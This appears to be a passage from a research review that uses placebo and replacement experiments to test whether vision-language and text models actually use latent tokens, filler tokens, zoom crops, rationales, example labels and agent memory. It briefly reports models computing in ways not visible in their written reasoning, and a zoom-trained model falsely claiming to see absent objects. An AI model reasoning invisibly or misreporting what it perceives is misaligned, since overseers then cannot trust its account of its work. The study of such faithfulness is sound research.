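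Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026), in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, describe how developers trained four such models, called LVR, Monet, ILVR and LanteRn. Training examples come with a helper image, usually a crop of the region that matters for the question. An image encoder, or a teacher model that sees the helper image, turns it into K target vectors z₁*, …, z_K*. The first stage of training then minimises

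L = L_text + γ × (1/K) Σₖ d(ẑₖ, zₖ*)

Here L_text penalises wrong words, ẑₖ is the k-th vector that the model generates, d is a distance and γ sets the weight of the second term. Except in Monet, the model also receives the target vectors as input while it learns to write the answer. A later stage usually drops the targets and rewards correct answers. At test time the model has no helper image, so it has to generate the vectors itself.

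According to the usual account, the vectors store visual evidence that words can't express. The reported gains seem to support this. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists scores on V*, a test of finding small details in photographs. The base model Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 76.4%, while LVR and Monet, both built on it, scored 81.7% and 83.3%.

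The base model is a weak baseline, however, because it had none of the extra training. *Beyond Visual Memory* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also lists the same model after ordinary fine-tuning without latent tokens, and it too scored 81.7% on V*. Averaged over four benchmarks, the base model scored 63.5%, the ordinary fine-tuned model 65.8% and Monet after its first stage 66.5%. With reinforcement learning added, the fine-tuned model scored 66.9% and Monet 67.6%. In both comparisons, Monet scored about 0.7 points higher than the model with comparable training but no latent tokens.

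### Replacing the latent tokens

Viveiros and colleagues let each trained model generate its latent tokens, then replaced them with zeros, random noise or tokens made from an unrelated image before the model wrote its answer. In a fourth condition, the end marker immediately followed the start marker, so the model had no latent tokens. They tested the models on V* and on BLINK, which asks about the location of objects and their spatial relations. On both tests, every model's accuracy stayed within 2 points of normal in at least one condition. Some scores rose. LVR, for example, answered 68% of the BLINK questions correctly with its own latent tokens and 76% with zeros.

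If even one replacement for a model's latent tokens leaves its accuracy unchanged, the model can reach that accuracy without the tokens' original content. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the replacement may be unlike anything the model saw in training. After its first training stage, Monet scored 70.2% on GQA, a test with multi-step questions about pictures. It scored 69.8% with latent tokens from another image but only 33.8% with zeros in their place. Testing only zeros would have suggested that Monet depended heavily on the tokens' content.

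BLINK and V* are small tests. V* has 191 questions, so 2 points are about four answers, and taking the best of four conditions makes a real loss harder to detect. Viveiros and colleagues found the same pattern on 3,000 questions from VisCoT, the main source of training data for three of the models. On those questions, ILVR scored 2.9 points lower when zeros replaced its latent tokens, but 1.3 points higher when tokens from another image did. The clearest exception was Monet on BabyVision, a set of synthetic visual puzzles. After its first stage, it scored 36.3% with its own latent tokens and at most 31.1% with any replacement. All of these scores were below the 38.5% that always choosing the most frequent option would give.

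### Redundant content and badly generated content

A model might ignore its latent tokens because they are poor, but still be able to use good ones. Viveiros and colleagues therefore gave the models the true vectors, computed from the helper images. This made little difference on VisCoT. After its first stage, LanteRn scored 79% with the true vectors, 78% with its own and 79% with none.

Researchers suspected that the training data had made LanteRn's latent tokens redundant, because the helper image was a crop of a picture the model already had and so added no information. To test this, they trained LanteRn on the same questions with meaningless placeholders, called pause tokens, instead of latent tokens. This version had the same number of steps but no access to the helper image. It scored 79%, the same as the version with latent tokens.

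They then masked the relevant region of the main picture but left the helper image intact, much as the translation experiments hid words from the captions. The true latent tokens now contained information that the model could not get elsewhere. A model trained on these examples scored 75% with the true tokens and 59% to 61% with uninformative ones.

In a third dataset, with nothing hidden, the model saw a shape and a rotated copy of it and had to pick the option in which a different shape had undergone the same rotation. The helper image showed the rotation. The model chose correctly 86% of the time with the true latent tokens but only 33% with its own. Guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

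The table compares the three datasets. In the last two columns, the model had true latent tokens during training.

| Training data | Pause tokens throughout | Uninformative tokens at test time | True tokens at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture plus crop | 79% | 78–80% | 79% |
| Masked picture plus crop | 59% | 59–61% | 75% |
| Shape rotation | 34% | 25–30% | 86% |

These columns correspond to Y(0,0), Y(1,0) and Y(1,1). For the whole picture, the training and use parts are both about zero. For the masked picture, the use part is 14 to 16 points and the training part is at most 2. For the rotations, the use part is 56 to 61 points and the training part is negative. The division is approximate because pause tokens and the test-time substitutes are different placebos. The placebo gain is unknown because the comparison has no model trained without extra tokens.

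Supplying the true tokens distinguishes two reasons why a model's own latent tokens may not help. With the whole picture, even true tokens made no difference, which fits the explanation that they were redundant. With the rotations, true tokens raised accuracy from 33% to 86%, so the model could use good content but didn't generate it. With its own tokens, it did no better than the model with pause tokens, which scored 34%. The 86% doesn't measure the model's own ability to rotate shapes, because the true tokens came from an image that already showed the rotated shape.

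The generated tokens were also too similar across examples. For LanteRn on the rotation data, the average cosine similarity (where 1 means identical direction) between the latent tokens of different examples was 0.98, compared with 0.90 for the true tokens. On VisCoT, the figures were 0.98 and 0.60. Errors probably accumulate as each generated vector becomes the input for the next. When Viveiros and colleagues gave LVR the true vectors for the first few steps, its later vectors came closer to their targets.

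### Presence and content

Guo and colleagues tested three separate parts of the latent block: the vectors (which they call slots), the start and end markers, and the format (the block's presence, position and length). They studied Monet, ILVR and their own method, MVH, each at two stages of training. They designed MVH to be the most favorable test of the storage account. Its training targets combine summaries of regions across the picture with details relevant to the question, and its slots varied more between examples than those of the other methods.

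Replacing the slots with zeros, noise or fixed vectors changed average accuracy by at most 2.7 points, which is small compared with a total accuracy of about 67%. But the largest change was for Monet, whose benefit over ordinary fine-tuning was only 0.7 points, so its slots could still contribute to that benefit. The replacement vectors could also have lowered accuracy because they were off-distribution. When Li and colleagues instead set all of Monet's latent tokens to one shared vector, its accuracy rose by 0.5 points on V* and fell by 1.0 and 0.7 points on two other benchmarks.

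Guo and colleagues also moved slots from one example to another, which avoids off-distribution values. The models then gave the other example's answer in 5.3% to 12.7% of cases. They compare this with the 25% expected from guessing among four options, but that baseline is too high. A model that ignores the transferred slots and is right 70% of the time would choose any particular wrong option about 10% of the time, which is close to the observed results.

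The markers alone preserved much of what the latent tokens contributed. For each model, the experimenters collected the questions that it answered correctly in normal operation but incorrectly when they blocked the whole latent block. They then kept the two markers and removed the slots between them. Marker-only coverage is the share of these gained questions that the model still answered correctly:

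coverage = (gained questions still solved with markers only) / (all gained questions)

Across the four benchmarks, coverage was 78% to 100% for MVH and ILVR. Monet's coverage was 45% to 90% after its first stage. After Monet's second stage, two of the four benchmarks had only two gained questions each, too few for a reliable estimate.

Coverage does not measure benefit, because blocking the markers stops a trained model from answering in its usual way, which may itself cause mistakes.

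Damaging the markers had a much larger effect than removing the block. When Guo and colleagues set the marker vectors to zero but kept their slots, average accuracy after the first stage fell by 58.5 points for MVH and 65.1 for ILVR. In nearly all runs on V*, both models kept opening new latent blocks and never finished. These losses are far larger than any benefit from latent tokens, and they occur because the markers control when the model enters and leaves latent mode. After its second stage, ILVR lost almost nothing under the same change, although its normal accuracy was about the same as before.

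So for MVH and ILVR, the presence of a latent block matters more than the content of its slots. The slots may still help by providing extra computation. When the experimenters replaced MVH's learned markers with unused symbols, accuracy fell sharply without slots, but including them recovered much of the loss. Viveiros and colleagues likewise found that their copy of ILVR scored 63% on V* normally, 65% with zeros in the slots and 46% with the slots removed. This disagrees with the full marker-only coverage that Guo and colleagues report for ILVR on V*, perhaps because the two groups tested separately trained versions of the model.

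### From input to latent token, and from latent token to answer

To store visual evidence, a latent token has to depend on the picture and question, and the answer has to depend on the token. To test whether tokens depend on the input, Li and colleagues collected latent tokens from Monet and LVR on 100 questions from five test sets, and from a third model, Mirage, on a planning task. Tokens at the same position were very similar across examples, even for different kinds of question, and usually became more similar with each step. To test whether answers depend on the tokens, they replaced the tokens of Monet and Mirage and found mostly small changes in accuracy.

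Because the first link fails, a replacement test can show less about the second. If a model's latent tokens are nearly the same for every question, swapping them between questions changes almost nothing, even if the model would respond to more varied tokens. MVH's more varied slots and the true vectors in Viveiros and colleagues' experiments provide better tests.

As a placebo test, Li and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on Monet's training data with one placeholder token in place of each helper image. This model scored 82.7% on V* and 72.5% on HR-Bench-4K, another test with high-resolution pictures. Monet scored 83.3% and 71.0%, although it had an additional stage of reinforcement learning. Most of Monet's improvement over the base model therefore doesn't require latent tokens with visual content.

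CapImagine, an alternative to latent tokens, describes the helper image in words. It scored 85.9% on V*, while a version trained with placeholders instead of the descriptions scored 82.7%, so the benefit from the descriptions was 3.2 points. In a test of whether CapImagine uses the descriptions, another language model rewrote them to lead to a wrong conclusion. CapImagine's accuracy fell 63.4 points, to 22.5%.

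The model clearly uses the descriptions. But these false descriptions act like the misleading hints discussed earlier, so the loss they cause isn't comparable to the small effect of replacing latent tokens with noise.

### Continuous thought in text-only models

Text-only language models can also reason with latent tokens. Hao and colleagues (2024) introduced a method called Coconut (chain of continuous thought). Training starts with written reasoning and replaces its steps, a few at a time, with vectors that the model feeds back to itself. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, reproduced the original results with GPT-2. Coconut scored 96.3% on the logic test ProsQA, compared with 77.7% for written reasoning. On school mathematics problems, Coconut scored 34.2% and written reasoning scored 42.0%.

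They then trained four larger models with each method and swapped the intermediate tokens between questions. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of answers that changed after the swap.

| Model | Written: accuracy | Written: answers changed | Latent: accuracy | Latent: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
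| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent tokens are mostly placeholders. The accuracy results support this, but between 8% and 23% of answers changed. The latent tokens therefore seem to have some influence, although about as many answers became correct as became wrong. The paper doesn't report how many answers would change if the same model ran twice, so some of these changes could be due to chance.

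The choice of test also matters, because the models learned latent reasoning on logic problems, whereas MMLU mostly tests knowledge, which may not require intermediate steps. The exchange was not repeated on ProsQA, where Coconut had its large advantage. Viveiros and colleagues cite a later study by Dilgren and Wiegreffe, in which experimenters could shorten or remove latent tokens without harming performance on logic problems, but the tokens mattered more in mathematics.

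### Blank tokens as extra computation

A Transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, and the computation at each token can use results from earlier positions. Extra tokens between a question and its answer therefore provide more places to store and combine intermediate results, even if the tokens are meaningless. They don't add layers, so they help mainly with work that the network can do in parallel.

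Goyal and colleagues proposed pause tokens for this purpose. According to the summary of their results in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), models trained with pause tokens from the start improved on several benchmarks, while adding the tokens only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

Filler tokens are similar, but they are ordinary symbols such as dots or numbers, and the model usually has no special training with them. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) reported in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common tests with filler than when they answered directly. Small Transformers could learn to use filler, but only with training designed for the purpose. The paper left open whether larger models might benefit from filler without such training.

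Many newer models benefit from filler tokens. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer mathematics problems without written reasoning. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45% without filler and 51% when the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the problem. Dots, a standard dummy text, and repeating the problem five times worked about as well. On generated arithmetic problems, filler that counted to 100 raised its score from 46.8% to 58.7%.

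The gains vary between models and tasks. In the same arithmetic test, filler made no significant difference to GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 or DeepSeek V3, and it lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.2% to 31.8%. Repeating the problem raised that score to 68.3%, so the model could benefit from extra tokens of another kind. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared 13 models on arithmetic and four-digit multiplication, using the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. Many improved, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus most of all, but GLM-5 did not improve significantly on either task. GPT-5.5 already solved 98.5% of the multiplications without filler, and it solved all of them with filler. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reported gains of up to 12.4 points for smaller models on multiple-choice questions, but long runs of padding tokens severely lowered most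 models' accuracy.

Filler text contains no information about the question, so any gain from adding it is a placebo gain. The gain could come from extra computation or from the change in the prompt, since models can be sensitive to wording. Brauer and colleagues provide evidence for extra computation. In one of their tasks, which involved solving a chain of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. Filler had no such effect on their tasks when it came before the question, where its positions couldn't attend to the problem.

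In another task, the model had to recall two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and add them. The first number was readable from the network's internal state early in the filler, the second later on, and the sum just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were still readable but the sum was not.

A model may not use information that can be read from its internal states, so Brauer and colleagues tested whether replacing those states changed its answers. They took pairs of addition problems that differed in only one number and copied the stored internal states at the filler positions from the first problem to the second. With 100 dots, the first problem's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the model's possible outputs for the second, and it became the model's answer in 13% of cases. In a similar test with the equations, copying changed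 the answer in 34.7% of cases but produced the first problem's answer in only 6.4%. The model therefore uses what it computes at the filler positions, even though the dots are the same in every problem.

This affects how to interpret the tests on latent visual tokens. Setting a token's input to zero removes the vector the model generated, but the network can still compute something useful at that position. Removing the positions is a stronger test because it removes that computation too. When Viveiros and colleagues did this on BLINK and V*, LVR and LanteRn lost at most one point, so these models didn't need the extra computation on those benchmarks either. Guo and colleagues varied the number of slots in MVH from 4 to 20 at test time, and its average accuracy changed by no more than 0.7 points.

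### Written reasoning that a model partly uses

A model can also make partial use of its written reasoning. In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on ALFWorld, the simulated household used in the prediction experiments. At each step the model saw an expert's action and an alternative that the untrained model had proposed. It wrote a rationale and chose one of the two. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for choosing the expert's action, regardless of the rationale.

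The experimenters then tested the model on 400 new pairs of actions, sometimes without a rationale and sometimes with a plausible but wrong one they had inserted.

| Condition | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with its own rationale | 45.00% | 86.50% |
| Correct with no rationale | 46.25% | 80.75% |
| Correct with a wrong rationale | 2.25% | 50.75% |
| Followed the wrong rationale | 81.75% | 28.25% |

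Removing the rationale lowered the trained model's accuracy by 5.75 points, or 23 of the 400 choices. So the model used its reasoning for some decisions but made most of them correctly without it. The drop is only about twice the standard error for two separate samples of this size, so the exact amount is uncertain. The unfamiliar format could also have caused part of the drop, since the model had learned to write a rationale before every choice.

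Liu and colleagues also measured the benefit of reasoning during this stage of training. They trained another model to choose without writing a rationale, then gave both models the same further training to act on their own. In simulated science experiments, the model that had reasoned scored 34.6 out of 100 and the other scored 28.1. The difference was smaller on household tasks in familiar rooms, where the model that had reasoned scored 96.2% and the other 94.5%. On household tasks in new rooms, the model that had not reasoned did slightly better, with 92.5% against 91.5%.

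Before training, the model did no better with its own rationale than without one, but it still used written reasoning, since it followed the inserted wrong rationale in more than 80% of cases. After training, it benefited from its own rationales and was much less likely to follow a wrong one.

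## A zoom tool given to vision-language models

A zoom tool gives the model a new view of the picture, which latent visual tokens do not. *DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical system. After each stretch of written reasoning, the model either answers or writes the coordinates of a rectangle. Software cuts that rectangle out of the original image, enlarges it and adds it to the model's input, and the model continues. Reinforcement learning rewards correct, properly formatted answers, with a bonus if the model used the tool before answering correctly.

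Training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 71.2% to 90.1% on V*, the test of small details, and from 65.3% to 72.6% on HR-Bench-8K, which has larger pictures. The model also began to zoom less often and more precisely. Zheng and colleagues conclude that it learned to gather visual evidence selectively. But training on thousands of questions about images could also improve the answers a model gives without zooming.

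### Accuracy with the tool on and off

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models with and without the tool throughout training to separate these effects. They trained two models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, on about 15,000 questions and rewarded only correct answers. Only Qwen3-VL-8B had earlier training with a zoom tool. The six benchmarks were V*, two versions of HR-Bench and three difficulty levels of VisualProbe, another test of visual search.

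Let A_on(t) and A_off(t) be a model's accuracy after t training steps with the tool on and off. Then:

- intrinsic change = A_off(t) − A_off(0)
- tool gap: G(t) = A_on(t) − A_off(t)
- tool-induced change = G(t) − G(0)

The intrinsic and tool-induced changes add up to the total change in A_on. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks.

| Model | Tool on | Tool off | Tool gap |
|---|---|---|---|
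| Qwen2.5-VL before training | 41.93% | 48.36% | −6.43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL after training | 65.35% | 63.36% | 1.99 |
| Qwen3-VL before training | 61.24% | 52.99% | 8.25 |
| Qwen3-VL after training | 74.23% | 69.31% | 4.92 |

With the tool on, Qwen2.5-VL improved by 23.42 points, of which 15.00 were intrinsic and 8.42 tool-induced. Qwen3-VL improved by 12.99 points. Its intrinsic change was 16.32 points, and its tool-induced change was −3.33 because the model improved more without the tool than with it.

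Ma and colleagues summarise a whole training run with the ratio

tool share = ∫|tool-induced change| dt / (∫|intrinsic change| dt + ∫|tool-induced change| dt)

The tool's share was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.1. The formula uses absolute values, so it measures how much each component moved, not how much it contributed to the gain. In Qwen3-VL, the 22% mostly reflects a shrinking tool gap. The result therefore doesn't show that over 70% of the gain is intrinsic, although other papers cite it for that claim.

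### Gain and harm

Ma and colleagues then split the tool gap by comparing each answer with the one the model gives when the tool is off:

G = call gain + no-call gain − call harm − no-call harm

- call gain = P(fail) × P(call | fail) × P(right | call, fail)
- call harm = P(succeed) × P(call | succeed) × P(wrong | call, succeed)

"Fail" and "succeed" describe the tool-off answer, and "right" and "wrong" describe the tool-on answer. The no-call terms have the same form but cover questions where the model doesn't use the available tool. Its answer may still change because the prompt contains a description of the tool.

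Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with the tool off. With the tool on, it zooms on 20 of the 40 questions it got wrong and corrects 6 of them. It also zooms on 30 of the 60 it got right and now gets 3 of them wrong. Among the questions where it doesn't zoom, it corrects one wrong answer and gets one previously right answer wrong. The accuracy gap between tool on and tool off is 6 + 1 − 3 − 1 = 3 points.

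Training mainly reduced the harm from zooming. When Qwen2.5-VL zoomed on a question it could answer without the tool, it got the answer wrong 39.8% of the time before training and 4.4% afterward. When it zoomed on a question it would otherwise have failed, its success rate rose only from 9.7% to 13.2%, a change within the margin of error. For Qwen3-VL, the error rate on the first kind of question fell from 15.7% to 6.8%, and the success rate on the second kind went from 41.1% to 36.6%.

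The correction rates partly reflect a change in the questions, because an improving model solves the easier ones without the tool and the harder ones remain. Ma and colleagues therefore also tracked the questions each model had failed at the start. Success after zooming rose substantially on this fixed set, but hardly at all on the questions that the model still couldn't answer without the tool.

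The tool could have helped more. The researchers examined 370 questions from three benchmarks that Qwen2.5-VL failed before and after training, with or without the tool. The model had not zoomed on 271 of them. The researchers sampled 100 of these and judged that it should have zoomed on 82. On the other 99 questions, the model did zoom, but it chose the wrong region in 52 and misread an adequate crop in 37. Adding a bonus for correct answers that used the tool made Qwen2.5-VL zoom more, which increased both gain and harm.

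### What switching the tool off measures

The intrinsic change may depend on the tool. Practice with crops could improve how a model reads whole pictures, and this improvement would count as intrinsic. The tool-off score could also be too low, because the training prompts always described the tool and a prompt without that description is unfamiliar.

Ma and colleagues checked this by training Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL without the tool. With the tool off, these versions scored 64.4% and 67.8%, while the versions trained with it scored 63.6% and 68.1%. The effect of training with the tool is therefore close to zero, although a benefit from practice and a loss from the unfamiliar prompt could cancel out. The comparison also can't rule out that Qwen3-VL's earlier training with the tool helped it.

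Another way to switch the tool off is to leave its description in the prompt but forbid its use. Before training, this lowered Qwen3-VL's average from 53.0% to 40.0%. Against that baseline, the tool would seem to add 21 points instead of 8. Ma and colleagues reject this baseline because part of the apparent gain would come from removing a handicap that the test created.

*Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that tools can help a model learn. The researchers trained the same starting model with and without visual tools, four times each. The models with tools learned faster and peaked at a score of 0.76, against 0.72 for the others, but then declined while the others kept improving. The tool gap peaked at 0.064 and fell to 0.036.

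Cui and colleagues also examined questions that the starting model failed alone but answered correctly with a tool's output. They measured the share of these that a model trained with tools could later solve without them, but a model trained without tools could not. When the necessary detail survived the shrinking of the picture before it enters the network, this share peaked at about 19% and ended at 14%. When the detail was lost, the share stayed near 2%, since training can help a model find details in its input but can't restore missing ones. The 14% is not a net gain, because the count leaves out questions that only the model trained without tools could solve.

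### Training with text-only reasoning

Zheng and colleagues also trained a model on the same data to reason only in text, without crops.

| Model | V* | HR-Bench-4K | HR-Bench-8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2% | 68.8% | 65.3% |
| Text-only reasoning | 88.5% | 75.4% | 60.8% |
| Reasoning with zoom | 90.1% | 75.1% | 72.6% |

*Thinking Once Is Enough* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) discusses this comparison alongside Ma and colleagues' results. On V*, text-only training achieved 17.3 of the 18.9 points gained with zoom, so most of the gain did not require crops. Mao and colleagues' own method keeps the parts of the picture that matter for the question prominent in the network's later layers. It raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on V* by 9.9 points without crops or further training, which supports the idea that the original input often contains the necessary detail. Mao and colleagues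 accept that a model still needs to zoom when its first view lacks that detail.

HR-Bench-8K seems to be such a case. Zheng and colleagues take the 11.8-point advantage there as evidence that looking again is "essential" for fine detail. But their text-only model scored lower than the untrained one, which suggests that run went badly. Cui and colleagues trained a model without tools, and its score on the same benchmark rose from 68.5% to 70.4%. In a later test, the finished DeepEyes model scored about the same on HR-Bench-8K with the tool off (72.6%) as with it on (72.0%). If the advantage is real, most of it comes from training with crops and little from having them at test time.

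### Replacing the crops

That later test comes from *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which Cui and colleagues cite for the claim that returned crops often have little effect on answers. Wang and colleagues let six trained models zoom as usual, but replaced every crop with one of the same shape from a random part of the picture. The table shows accuracy on V*. In the last column, models had to answer when they reached their limit of 12 zooms.

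| Model | Tool off | Real crops | Random crops | Random crops, forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | – |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | – |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 73.0% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 36.6% |

The claim fits DeepEyes, which zoomed about once per question and was as accurate with random crops as with real ones. Thyme zoomed only about once in ten questions, so its result is weak evidence about its use of crops. Pixel Reasoner lost 2.1 points on V* but 15.1 on a test of everyday scenes.

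The other three models clearly respond to the crops. They often tried again when a crop didn't show what they had requested. Mini-o3 went from 2.1 to 9.1 zooms per question and reached the limit in 85% of cases. Forcing the Qwen3-VL models to answer recovered much of the loss, but their accuracy stayed below what it was with the tool off. As with misleading hints, false crops lower accuracy more than real ones raise it.

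Wang and colleagues also replaced single crops while keeping the preceding text fixed. They measured the model's margin, the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most likely wrong one. For DeepEyes, a real crop raised the margin by 0.412 and a random crop by 0.359, so most of the increase did not depend on what the crop showed. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a real crop raised it by 0.200 and a random crop by 0.001.

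Even in Qwen3-VL-8B, the benefit was concentrated in a minority of attempts. Wang and colleagues call an attempt calibrated if the model was not already confident, a crop raised its margin for the correct answer, and the model stopped zooming in time. These attempts were 21% of the total and contributed 7.6 points, slightly more than the tool's net benefit of 6.9 points. Some of this concentration follows from the definition, which selects attempts where a crop favoured the correct answer.

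In *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced every returned crop with a short text placeholder in both training and testing, so that the model would not be tested on inputs unlike those it was trained on. After training on 65,000 examples, the model with placeholders averaged 71.2% on six benchmarks and the model with real crops averaged 69.8%. They conclude that the useful part of a zoom is the text the model writes when requesting it, which describes what to look for and where. But the original model averaged 73.9% on the same benchmarks when answering directly without tools, so the experiment shows that crops were unnecessary in a setting where zoom training brought no benefit over direct answering.

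### Training on questions that need the crop

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Learning to Think with Images Faithfully via Adaptive Data Selection* that models ignore crops because they can answer many training questions without them. When they repeated the DeepEyes training, accuracy on V* with the tool off rose from 71.9% to 83.3%. Meanwhile, among crops that didn't contain the object in question, the share in which the model claimed to see it rose from 51.7% to 100%. A reward for correct answers doesn't discourage these false claims if the model can answer from the whole picture.

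While training their own model, FaithTwI, Zhao and colleagues kept a question about a small object only if showing the current model the correct crop raised its accuracy by at least a set amount. They also rewarded correct answers without the tool when the model could answer reliably that way, which makes the tool-off test closer to what the model saw in training. FaithTwI judged correctly whether a crop contained the object in 94.5% of cases, compared with 50.0% for DeepEyes.

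On HR-Bench-8K, the tool at first lowered FaithTwI's accuracy from 68.8% to 62.4%. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 77.3% with the tool and 71.5% without it. Ma and colleagues' formulas divide the improvement as follows:

- total change = 77.3 − 62.4 = 14.9 points
- intrinsic change = 71.5 − 68.8 = 2.7 points
- tool-induced change = (77.3 − 71.5) − (62.4 − 68.8) = 5.8 + 6.4 = 12.2 points

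Here the tool-induced change accounts for 82% of the improvement. About half of it came from eliminating the initial harm, and the rest from a new advantage of having the tool.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a version without the tool, which scored 70.6%. The tool's benefit was therefore 6.7 points, of which 5.8 disappeared when they switched it off after training. The remaining 0.9 points could reflect better learning, but with 800 questions and one reported run of each model, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

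## Stored experience and worked examples given to language models

Training with a zoom tool changes a model's parameters, so part of the gain can remain when the tool is gone. A language model can also do better because of material in its prompt, such as worked examples, records of past attempts or a list of lessons. Its parameters stay the same. The benefit is then the difference in score between prompts with and without the material, and it has no training part. Let Y(real), Y(placebo) and Y(none) be one model's scores with the real material, with a placebo and with neither. Then:

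Y(real) − Y(none) = [Y(placebo) − Y(none)] + [Y(real) − Y(placebo)]

The first bracket is the placebo gain and the second is the use part. If a prompt helps just as much after an experimenter scrambles some of its content, something else in the prompt must be helping, such as its format, topic or length.

### Worked examples with random labels

A prompt for classifying film reviews might contain several reviews labeled "positive" or "negative", followed by one without a label. Researchers call this in-context learning, and the model may work out the rule from the labeled reviews.

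Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether worked examples need correct labels to help a language model. They used six models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters and up to 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, with 16 examples in each prompt. When they replaced the correct labels with labels drawn at random from the possible ones, nearly all the models lost between 0 and 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Even with every label wrong, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) kept 97% of the improvement that correctly labelled examples gave it on multiple-choice questions. On classification it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no examples.

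Random labels are a placebo only for the pairing of texts and labels. The examples still show which labels are possible, what kind of text to expect and how a text and its label fit together. Min and colleagues changed each of these separately:

- Random English words in place of the labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted a label from the text. When the model instead estimated how likely the text was given each label, the loss was at most 2 points, perhaps because it never had to produce a label.
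- Random sentences from an unrelated collection in place of the example texts lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups.
- Prompts that listed only the texts or only the labels were generally no better than prompts without examples.

The format of worked examples alone can preserve most of the gain they provide. MetaICL, a model given extra training on prompts containing worked examples, kept 95% of its improvement on classification when the examples were unrelated sentences with random labels.

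Min and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned to connect praise with the word "positive" during their original training, and that the examples mainly show them which task to perform. If so, examples may not be enough to teach a model a rule it doesn't already know.

### When the labels matter

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) replies that these averages hide large differences between tasks. On one hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy was about 80 points higher with all labels correct than with all labels wrong. Across 17 classification datasets, accuracy fell by an average of about 0.31 points for each percentage point increase in wrong labels. Random labels are wrong half the time in a two-class task, so this rate implies a loss of about 15 points, far more than the earlier paper's 2.6. However, the two papers scored the models differently, and the 0.31 estimate covers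 only models that predict the label from the text, the method more sensitive to wrong labels.

The paper also proposes a measure called the ground-truth label effect ratio:

GLER = [Y(correct labels) − Y(random labels)] / [Y(correct labels) − Y(no examples)]

This ratio is the use part divided by the benefit. The paper limits it to values between 0 and 1, which hides cases like the misleading hints, where the loss is larger than the whole benefit.

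The tasks on which wrong labels did little harm were mainly those where the models barely beat guessing even with correct labels. If a model learns nothing from correctly labeled examples, wrong labels can't make it learn less, so including such tasks makes labels look less important than they are. Min and colleagues also mention that several of their models were no better than chance on many classification datasets.

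Some of the large losses come from a change in label proportions. In the hate-speech data, one label is much more common than the other, so assigning labels at random changes their proportions as well as which text each label is paired with. When the experimenters balanced the labels in the examples, accuracy on datasets like this one depended less on correct labels. It still fell by 0.31 points for each percentage point of wrong labels with GPT-J and by 0.19 with GPT-NeoX, a larger model.

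Models can also learn to pair inputs with labels when the label names don't hint at their meaning. They did better when letters or numbers consistently replaced the real labels than when the labels were random. Sensitivity to wrong labels generally rose with model size up to about 6 billion parameters, then levelled off.

All of these models date from 2022 or earlier. The test with altered rewards in *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement*, described earlier, gave a similar result on newer models.

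### Agents that store their experience

Some language-model agents keep a memory of earlier tasks and add relevant parts of it to the prompt for a new one. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) tests whether such agents depend on what the memory contains. It covers four agent frameworks, ten language models and nine sets of tasks, including household simulations, websites, mathematics and factual questions.

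One framework, ExpeL, collects its experience in advance. Dynamic Cheatsheet and ReasoningBank update their memories after each task, and G-Memory does the same for a team of agents. The memories hold two kinds of material. Raw experience is a step-by-step record of a successful attempt, much like a worked example. Condensed experience is a set of general lessons that a language model has drawn from successes and failures, such as advice to refine a search that returns the wrong person. The experimenters altered each kind in several ways:

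| Change | Raw records | Condensed lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | Heading without records | Heading without lessons |
| Shuffle | Steps in random order | – |
| Irrelevant | Records of unrelated tasks | Remarks on unrelated subjects |
| Corrupt | – | Error codes in place of some words |
| Filler | – | Strings of symbols |

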